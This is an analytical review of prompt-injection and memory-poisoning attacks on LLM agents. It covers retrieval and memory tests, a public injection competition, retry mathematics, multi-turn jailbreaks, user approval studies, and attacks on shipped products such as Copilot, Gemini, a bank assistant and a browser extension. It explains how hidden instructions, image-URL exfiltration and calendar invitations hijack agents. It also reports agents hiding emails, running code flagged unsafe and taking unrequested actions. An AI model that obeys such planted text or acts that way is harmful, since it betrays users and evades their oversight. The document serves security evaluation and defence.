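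Direct insertion also did not reliably predict how well the attack worked after retrieval. Its success rate was lower than the full attack's in some columns and higher in others, perhaps because the added words changed how relevant the email seemed to the model. With ten questions and five repeats of each, the smaller differences could be chance.

The tests didn't cover systems that combine this kind of search with keyword matching, or that re-rank the results before the model sees them. Either method might stop the attack. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are far behind current models, so the retrieval rates are probably a better guide to today's agents than how often the models followed the attacker's instructions.

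### Poisoned memories among ordinary ones

Text that an agent stores in memory can influence many later sessions, but only if the agent retrieves it again. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the attacker controls a document and has no direct access to memory. After reading the document, ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases. In tests of memories meant to change the agent's actions, the whole attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time when the user's next request was close to the attacker's goal, and at most 5% of the time when it wasn't.

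An agent's memory is easier to poison when it holds few other records. MINJA, an attack from 2025, lets an ordinary user plant false records in a memory that several users share. The MINJA paper reported that the attack stored the records more than 95% of the time and usually succeeded more than 70% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) retested it on an agent that looks up medical records. There, the attack tries to make the agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. Starting from an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six ordinary records already in memory, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

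The rates rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three. But by then the attacker had added four records to the original six, so the agent was retrieving nearly everything. This supports the idea that competition from ordinary records had stopped the attack. Sunil and colleagues add that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital system, which would hold millions of records. That is plausible, but planted records compete mostly with records about the same patient, and there may be few of those. The experiment also used only one pair of patients.

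In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. They planted text once, in the result of a tool call, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. In the most demanding version, the agent's memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation.

| Memory system | Stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions where the attack succeeded | Runs with at least one later success |
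|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Retrieval and later success were lower in every system than in the same test without the earlier conversations. The attack no longer worked on Letta, which had retrieved the text in 55.7% of later sessions in the test without those conversations. On Memora, it still succeeded at least once in nearly half of the runs. Each run had about 21 later sessions on average, so even a small chance of success per session adds up over a run.

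A fuller memory therefore weakens these attacks, though how much they weaken depends on the memory system. Testing one system with an empty memory can't support a claim about agents in general. Fifty sessions is also a short history for an assistant that someone uses every day.

Some attacks also depend on how the memory system works. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which a system that removes duplicates would prevent.

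### What the attacker knows

Many attackers have neither white-box nor black-box access, and must send one message without learning what happened. Hofer and colleagues compared white-box and black-box attacks on 80 pairs of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo. The white-box search surrounded the attacker's instruction with meaningless characters. In the black-box search, GPT-5 wrote the text and received the agent's full reply and tool calls after each attempt. The researchers also tested whether knowing the user's exact task helped the attacker.

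| Search | Knows the user's task? | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | 23.0% | Below 1% |
| White-box | No | 24.1% | Below 1% |
| Black-box | Yes | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| Black-box | No | 45.2% | 4.7% |

The white-box figures for GPT-5 come from texts developed on open-weight models, because the researchers had no access to GPT-5's parameters. For a single task, the black-box search took less than half as long as the white-box one, but its success depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, the success rate without knowledge of the task fell from 45.2% to 10.7%.

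Knowing the user's exact task made almost no difference to the average success rate. When the researchers repeated the search four times on GPT-5, general-purpose texts succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for texts written for the exact task. Authors can therefore often drop the assumption that the attacker knows the request, at least when measuring obedience. The Enron tests showed that knowing the request matters more for getting the text retrieved.

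General-purpose texts never worked on GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which the attacker hadn't practised on. Some of the goals contained details a stranger would be unlikely to know, such as the ID number of a file to delete.

Black-box access that shows the attacker every reply and tool call is a large advantage, which even competitors in the public email contest didn't have. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), which tests attacks on memory, gives a more careful account of the feedback an attacker gets. Its attacker knows the system prompt, the memory system and the tools, because an attacker could build a copy of a public product and practise on it. The only feedback the attacker gets from the real target is whether the stolen data arrives.

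This is less convincing for a company's private agent, which an outsider can't copy so easily. Practising on a different model can also be a poor substitute. The white-box texts failed on GPT-5, although one version worked 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only for the white-box texts. Black-box texts, which are ordinary prose, might transfer better.

### When the attacker is a service the user relies on

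Some attackers have legitimate access, because a personal agent that compares products has to read what their providers write about them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a provider that adds instructions for the agent to its own product's record. The provider can't see anything about the user, change the facts about the product or give the agent new permissions. Its instructions tell the agent to favour the product, connect it to what the agent knows about the user's needs, and offer help with the next step. The provider doesn't know why the user might want the product, but the agent has the information to work that out.

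GPT-5 played the assistant in three simulated environments, and six models played the users. The instructions raised the share of users who chose the provider's product from 9.5% to 86.9% in one environment, from 15.9% to 62.8% in another, and from 27.0% to 60.6% in the third. In the environment with the largest gain, when GPT-5 also played the user, telling the assistant to favour the product raised the share from 11.8% to 43.8%, and telling it to find personal reasons as well raised the share to 79.9%.

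The assumption that the provider can write the text needs no justification, since every provider can describe its own product. The attack also passes the redundancy test, because permission to describe a product doesn't include control over the customer's agent. It fails the test if the provider wants something it already has. A hotel that holds a guest's passport details gains nothing by extracting them from her agent, but it would gain by getting the agent to recommend a more expensive room.

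Other conditions were more favourable to the provider. Each task offered only three products, so the provider didn't have to compete with hundreds of others for a place, and its product always met the user's core requirements. The baseline was neutral content rather than the sales copy a real provider would write. If good advertising would win many of the same customers, the instructions add less than these figures suggest. All the users were models, so the percentages don't estimate how often people would agree.

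The line between persuasion and attack is also unclear. A provider may reasonably write a product description with agents in mind. In the study's sample text, though, the provider posed as the platform and told the agent not to recommend a competitor. Impersonation is easier to condemn than persuasion, and testing the two separately would show how much of the effect depends on the impersonation.

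### Which access assumptions need evidence

Authors can assume with little argument that an outsider can publish a web page, send an email or calendar invitation, open an issue on a public repository, or describe their own product. Attackers also commonly know how a public product works and practise on a copy of it.

Attack papers need evidence that the agent will find the attacker's text among a realistic set of competing texts, and that it will retrieve a planted memory after weeks of ordinary use. They also need evidence when they assume that an attacker can edit a company's documents, persuade people to install a tool, guess what a user will ask, or watch a private agent's replies.

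An attacker who controls the system prompt, the memory database or the user's computer doesn't need most attacks. An author who assumes such control has to name something the attacker gains from the attack and couldn't get as easily without it.

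## Single turns, repeated attempts and what the user does

Most attack tests score only one turn once the attacker's text has reached the model. This can overstate the danger, because the researchers have usually written the conversation that leads up to the attack, nobody watches the agent at work, and nobody checks the result before it takes effect. It can also understate the danger, because real attackers may be able to try again, lead up to a request over several messages, or leave text in the agent's memory that takes effect weeks later. The size of the error in a single-turn success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets and what the user does in the meantime.

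### A competition with prepared conversations

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, held on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded.

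The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for work such as shopping or finance, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains the attacker's instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

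The organisers wrote each conversation up to the point where the agent reads the attacker's text. Competitors could fill in one marked space in an email, file, web page or other outside source. They saw the whole prepared conversation, including which tools the agent had already used, but not the tools' full definitions. They also knew which tool call they had to cause, including its arguments. The agent then had one turn, after which competitors saw its response and could revise their text for another attempt.

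Dziemian and colleagues call this more permissive than real conditions. Real attackers see little of an agent's conversation or tools, and would have to find out separately what a tool is called or which ID number an email has. The researchers also note that the setup restricted competitors, who couldn't use one response to prepare the next step of the same conversation. They describe their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The results are an upper bound only if the competitors came close to finding the best attacks.

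Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four trial scenarios, competitors successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a computer (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because the prepared conversations in them came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training more closely. If so, the way researchers write the prepared conversation can change the success rate.

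The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. The lower rate counts every exchange with an agent, so it is closer to the chance that any one try works. The judges scored only the 67,634 exchanges that competitors submitted, and 12.8% of those succeeded. This higher rate covers only tries that competitors had already seen and thought worth submitting.

Some conditions made the models easier targets than they might be in use. The organisers turned off extended reasoning in most of the models, to be fair to models without it. When they later reran a selection of successful attacks, 35% worked on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. The scenarios also ended with the agent's turn, so an agent that put a backdoor in a program counted as compromised, although in many teams somebody else would review the code before release.

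### Attacks that have to stay hidden

In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the attack had to escape the user's notice. A program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's visible reply on criteria that always included concealment, and the attack had to score above 7 out of 10 on each criterion. The other seven scenarios used only the program's check.

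The published 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro counts only attempts in which the agent completed the harmful action and its reply also passed the check. About 16% of attempts completed the action, and about 53% of those passed the check. On Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the harmful actions also passed, so the agent must have acted for the attacker in roughly 2% of attempts, four times the published rate.

Whether those extra cases matter depends on the harm. A user who reads that her assistant has marked a deadline email as read can open the email. If she reads that it has sent her password to a stranger, she can change it, but the stranger may already have used it. The competition's rates are a sensible measure for attacks that fail once somebody notices them, such as a backdoor in code, but for payments and leaks they leave out attacks that caused harm even though the user could see what had happened.

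The concealment test could also be too easy to pass, because the judge read only the agent's final reply. Most agent products keep a log of tool calls that would reveal the attack. Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. In a survey of 115 software practitioners, however, 67.0% said they checked an agent's logs or written reasoning (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*). Someone who asks for a summary of her email has much less reason to check the log, because the summary was meant to save her reading.

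### What retries add

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If every try has the same chance p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, 100 tries would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, ten tries would succeed at least once about 59% of the time.

These figures can be badly wrong for a particular target, partly because an average hides differences between targets. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance per try on one assistant in ten and no chance on the other nine. The average is 0.5%, which the formula turns into a 39% chance of success after 100 tries, but an attacker who tries 100 times on each assistant will break into only about 10% of them. Differences of this kind always push the true figure below the formula's, because extra tries add little where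 an attack already works and nothing where it can't.

In the competition, Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or 324 per scenario on average. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, competitors should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, or 30 of the 37, but they broke 13. Part of the gap is because competitors didn't spread their efforts evenly, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

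The attacker's wording also matters. When the researchers reran successful attacks, those that had broken Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. If success were mostly luck, the rerun rate would have been close to the original rate of about 0.5%. Resending a text that failed is therefore less likely to succeed than the formula suggests, and resending one that worked is far more likely to.

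Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees what went wrong can improve. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker went from 13 successes after 150 queries to 34 after 320, where a constant success rate would have given about 26. With only 100 tasks the difference could be chance, though we would expect it from an attacker that learns.

The formula also ignores the victim. A failed attempt may alert the user, who can then block the sender or turn the agent off. Let s be the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that it gives the attacker away and ends the attack. If neither happens, the attacker is back where they started, so the chance P of ever succeeding satisfies

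P = s + (1 − s − d)P, which gives P = s / (s + d).

With s at 0.5% and d at 5%, even an attacker with unlimited attempts succeeds only 9% of the time. The concealment results roughly indicate the ratio for an attack that has to stay hidden. If the user notices every harmful action that shows in the agent's reply, and nothing else alerts them, a persistent attacker would succeed before being noticed about 24% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers would succeed more often against users who skim their agent's replies.

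Attackers can avoid some of this by practising on their own copy of a product, or by trying once on each of many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. If the email works on 0.5% of the assistants that read it, the attacker can expect five victims on average. That average is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent, but the spread around it is not. If all thousand people use the same model, the email may fail on all of them or work on hundreds.

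### Measured results of repeated attempts

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, measured the effect of retries. It tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated applications against five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first try. After 25 tries at each goal, the average success rate rose to 80%.

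Anthropic has published similar figures for later models. According to a summary by SuperAlign, which writes about AI security, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer without extra safeguards. An attacker with 200 tries succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without the safeguards.

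The table compares these results, and those of Yang and colleagues' memory tests, with the results expected if each try were independent. For the memory tests, each later session counts as a try.

| Test | One try | Repeated tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| SuperAlign on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
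| Yang and colleagues: text stored in Memora | 5.3% | 45.2% after about 21 sessions | 68% |

All three fall well short of what the formula predicts, but retries still helped the attacker much more than a single try would suggest. At 17.8% per try, ten independent tries would have passed 85%, a rate the real attacker didn't reach in 200 tries. A single-try rate doesn't show which targets would eventually give way, so papers need to test retries instead of calculating their effect.

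Improving an attack can raise its success rate more than repeating it. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for the same Claude model. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others. The success rate rose from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated applications.

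Few developers report results by number of attempts. When VentureBeat compared their disclosures in early 2026, Anthropic gave rates for one to 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google gave no such rates. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are averages over attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol when the attacker is the user and 3.77% when the instructions arrive through a tool. Neither figure is the probability of a breach in a real product, as the article notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the newer model as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

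An average success rate isn't enough to judge an agent's safety, even when the attacker gets many tries. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's account of Anthropic's tests, reports a success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that worked, the attacker succeeded less than once per scenario on average. Those successes could be spread over most of the scenarios or concentrated in one or two, and a company needs to know which to tell whether its own agent is safe.

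Some targets withstand many attempts. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running Opus 4.6, which was instructed not to reveal credentials or run commands because of anything in an email. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were a fair sample of what attackers would send, the true success rate is probably below 0.05%. But at 0.05%, an attacker who sent one email to each of 1,000 such assistants would still have a 39% chance of at least one success. Willison takes the result as a sign that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

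### Attacks that build up over a conversation

A jailbreaker can spread an attack over a whole conversation and start a new one at any time. Crescendo, an early multi-turn attack, begins with innocent questions and moves towards the forbidden request in steps that each seem harmless. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts Crescendo's success rate above 70%.

 

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* also cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues at Scale AI, who collected multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. The paper treats the study as evidence that people could still use their creativity to get past automated defences.

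*MultiBreak* (2026) supports the idea that single-turn tests miss some of the danger. It compares multi-turn conversations to single prompts with the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations succeeded more often, and longer ones did better than shorter ones. But the single prompts came from a different attack method, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference.

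Comparisons that don't limit the number of tries are harder to interpret. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, jailbroke GPT-5.2 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in multi-turn scenarios. About 35 independent tries, each with a 4.3% chance of success, would also give a 78.5% chance of at least one success. Unless the two tests allowed the same number of queries, part of the increase may come from trying more often rather than from the conversation.

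In other studies, most successes came early. The attacker in *PsychJail* (2026) had up to five turns to persuade each of four models. The median success came on the first turn, and the mean was between 1.20 and 1.37 turns. But the attacker's training gave larger rewards for earlier success, which discouraged slower approaches. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), a multi-turn attack on ten leading models, the most effective framing succeeded on the first turn 72% of the time. A high success rate for a multi-turn attack therefore doesn't prove that the later turns helped.

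To separate these effects, *MT-JailBench* (2026) fixes the number of turns, the number of retries and the judging method, then changes one part of the attack at a time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task. The last distinction matters most for agents, because an agent may agree to the first step of a fraud but refuse to make the payment at the end.

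In Anthropic's tests of requests to interfere with elections, Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt responded harmlessly to 99.67% of the harmful single-turn requests, but appropriately in only 90% of the multi-turn tests. The two tests used different cases and standards, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of extra turns alone. But one conversation shows how extra turns can help an attacker. A user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model refused each time, but while refusing it described how somebody could put such a list together, which a judge who counted only refusals would have missed.

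Indirect attackers rarely get this kind of conversation, because they usually can't see the agent's replies. They can see replies from agents that respond in public or take part in group chats, such as those on GitHub and in OpenClaw, so it makes sense for attack papers on those agents to test several turns.

### What users approve

Some attacks start only when the user makes a request. The office worker has to ask for a summary, and LayerX's calendar attack worked only after the user told Claude to take care of recent events. A test that starts after the request assumes that the user has already made it. Many products also require the user's approval before the agent does something risky. An attack paper that leaves out this step assumes that the user approves everything, and relying on the step as a defence means assuming that users read what they are approving.

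Programmers' own accounts suggest that some users check permission requests carefully and others don't. Of the 107 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues asked about these requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People tend to overrate their own caution, so these answers probably overstate how careful users are.

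Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how often people refuse dangerous permission requests. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If users did no better than the testers, asking for approval would reduce a 5% attack success rate only to 4.3%.

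Anthropic published this study to support a product change, and its testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. The company also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. That figure doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which is more telling because it suggests they are willing to say no when they have something worth reading.

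People without a software background did better in a different test. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of the seven overreaching actions. One fairly innocent action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, raised that average because 88% approved it. The approval rate was about 32% for the other six, which included reading private messages and posting the user's travel plans in public.

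The agent came up with these unrequested actions without an attacker's prompting, but an attacker might want several of them. The participants may have caught more than Anthropic's testers because the requests described each action in plain language, or because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. A user who sees one dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones has less reason to stay alert. An injected request might also be harder to spot than an agent's own clumsy one, since the attacker can choose an action that fits the task.

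Participants were no more careful when they received fewer approval requests. In another version of the test, they first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, which reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. They still approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Most had set their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision without making it easier. Yan cautions that the approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because this group saw only the actions its own rules left for it to decide.

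Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script can seem routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Steps that are harmless on their own can also combine to cause harm, as when an agent reads a confidential file and later sends a message. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment with 80 people on whether an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions helps them notice such combinations.

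Many programmers no longer review individual actions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have instead started in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. A test with no human approval is therefore realistic for many Claude Code users if it includes the classifier.

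The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. That result covers only obvious dangers, and attackers can design commands to get past the classifier. On a set of synthetic attacks built to find its weaknesses, the classifier missed 12% before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the whole system against indirect injection, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at each scenario tended to succeed or fail together, the test would be closer to 72 independent trials, and the limit would be about 4%. The attackers had developed their texts against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models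 in the test.

In the same evaluation, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of OpenAI's Codex. Those 42 successes could come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, in which case an attacker would have to keep trying. They could also come from five scenarios that worked nearly every time, and then an attacker would only need to find one of them.

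## Attacks on shipped products and attacks by real adversaries

Tests like these show what an attacker could do, which may differ from what attackers have done. Evidence about real systems comes in three grades. If researchers break a product that people use, that proves the attack was possible. Planted instructions found on a public website prove that someone tried an attack, and a victim's documented loss proves that an attacker succeeded. Headlines and paper titles often don't distinguish between these. The title of a well-known 2025 paper describes an attack on Microsoft's office assistant as "real-world", meaning that the product was real, not that a criminal used the attack.

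### Copilot and Gemini in 2025

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal an organisation's data by sending one employee an email. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses the employee's mail and files to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack step by step. In February 2025, another group told Google about a series of attacks on its Gemini assistants. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes these attacks in 14 scenarios.

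| Link | EchoLeak (Copilot) | Invitation attacks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | An email from any outsider | An email, calendar invitation or shared file from someone who knows the victim's address |
| User action | Asks a question that makes Copilot retrieve the email | Asks about coming events or recent mail and, in some attacks, then says something like "thanks" |
| Permissions | Reading the user's mail and files | Editing the calendar, controlling home devices and, on Android, opening other apps |
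| Outcome | Confidential data reached an outside server | Gemini deleted events, opened a window and streamed video of the user |
| Fix | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025 | Google added confirmations, stricter handling of links and injection filters by June 2025 |

Copilot had no tool for sending email, but it leaked confidential details by putting them into the web address of an image. The user's own program sent out that address when it tried to load the image. The attack got past a filter for planted instructions, a filter for links in Copilot's answers, and a rule about where images could come from. A threat model that listed only Copilot's tools would have ruled out a leak caused by a stranger. Showing that an agent can't leak data therefore requires checking what the surrounding software does with the agent's answers, as well as whether the agent has a tool for sending data.

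Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click on anything. But the user still has to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. They make the modest assumption that the employee sometimes asks for things like a summary of recent mail.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Such scores measure how easy an attack is to launch and how much harm it could do, not how many people it has harmed. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, and it was fairly well placed to check because the stolen data passed through one of its own services.

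Victims of ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, would have been less likely to notice. The service's own servers sent the request carrying the data, so it might leave no trace in the victim's browser or on their employer's computers. The researchers who found the attack reported that it succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

The attacks on Gemini took little skill. Nassi and colleagues put short instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and tested them only on their own accounts and homes. Google had separated the part of Gemini that reads calendars from the parts that control other things, so that one part couldn't directly start another. The researchers got around this by delaying the action until the user's next message.

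But an invitation doesn't always reach the victim's calendar. Google lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people probably keep the default setting. They also point out that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a boss, a spouse or a former friend, who would get past the known-senders setting. Few attack papers consider such people. Some of these people wouldn't need the attack, since a spouse who lives in the house can open the window by hand, but a boss who wants to know where an employee is has no equally easy way to find out.

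The paper rates 73% of the threats it analyses as high to critical risk, partly because it rates most of the attacks "very likely". That label comes from six scores between 0 and 3. Most of the attacks get 3 for needing only ordinary equipment, 2 for needing some computing skill, 3 for working at any time, 2 for needing only the victim's address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare, and 2 for relying on something users often do. The average is

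(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and anything from 2.4 up counts as very likely. None of the six scores covers how often the model obeys, whether the victim has a window that Gemini can open, or whether anyone wants to open it. The number measures how easy an attack is to attempt. It is also close to the boundary, since taking one point off any score would lower the label to "likely".

Both companies took about four months to deploy their fixes, and anyone else who found the same flaws in that time could have exploited them. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks. Nassi and colleagues estimate that the fixes could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. But other researchers hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations in January 2026, so the fixes didn't permanently prevent attacks by that route.

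The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) argues in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, a comment on the Gemini attacks, that there is no way to block prompt injections as a class. Google's security team takes a similar view. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one solves and moves on from. If they are right, a fix is evidence that one attack has stopped working, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the threat model behind that attack.

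### Penetration tests of two private products

Companies also let professional testers attack their products, usually without publishing the results. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research, May 2026) describes two such tests from 2025. It doesn't name the products, but it explains who the attacker was, what the testers could see and which protections failed.

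One product is an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes when the repository's owner tags an issue. The testers considered an outsider who could read the code and open issues but change nothing. The outsider could get the assistant to propose a harmful fix by inventing an error report, because the assistant often treated the report as correct even when the code contradicted it. The outsider could also get the assistant to run commands on the computers that hosted it. From there, the testers reached cloud storage holding copies of other repositories that used the assistant.

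The developers had relied on three protections:

- They treated the owner's tag as consent to everything the assistant did. But attackers can hide instructions in an issue so that the assistant reads them and a person looking at the page doesn't.
- They limited the assistant to a list of approved commands. But some approved commands can start other programs.
- They trusted the monitoring that already protected their servers. It raised no alarm, because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

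The testers had the assistant's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy to attack. Eykholt and colleagues say this access only saved time. That is plausible, because outsiders could practise on their own repositories and the assistant posted detailed replies even when an attack failed. But the test can't show how much longer an outsider would have needed.

The other product lets customers build their own agents. The attacker was a customer, so the attack wasn't an indirect injection. When the testers asked for code that would let them control the server remotely, the model flagged it as unsafe and then ran it anyway. But they didn't need the model, because a debugging page let customers run code directly. The server did little to isolate that code, and data from one session could remain in the next. A company could make the same mistakes in a product without AI.

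Two tests can't show how common such flaws are, and Eykholt and colleagues report what worked without saying how often. Their results still count against the idea that private products are safer because companies review them more strictly. They also help explain why confirmed attacks are hard to find. The systems didn't always log the agent's intermediate steps, so a company investigating a theft might see which commands ran but not which text caused them.

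### A bank transfer and a browser extension

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) of the security company Blue41 describe an attack on the assistant of Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it delivered a personalised phishing message.

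Anyone who can send the customer money can use this channel, but a bank transfer comes from an account, so the sender is easier to trace than a stranger with a free email address. The demonstration does not show a loss, which would require the customer to fall for the message. But customers have more reason to trust a warning inside their bank's app than one in an email.

The best-documented product attack of July 2026 involves Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the company Manifold Security found that another extension could start any of nine built-in tasks by faking a click. Some of these tasks read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude still asks the user to approve the task by default, but a user who has chosen to let Claude act without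 asking gets no warning.

The attacker has to persuade the victim to install a rogue extension that can run scripts on Claude's website. The attack is redundant if the extension has permission for every website, because it can then read the victim's Gmail without Claude. But if the extension has permission only for Claude's site, the attack gives it access that the browser would otherwise refuse.

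TechRadar reports that the attack worked with three Claude models, which suggests that the fault is in the extension and that a more resistant model wouldn't fix it. The attacker doesn't write any text for the model to obey, so a benchmark of planted instructions would miss the flaw.

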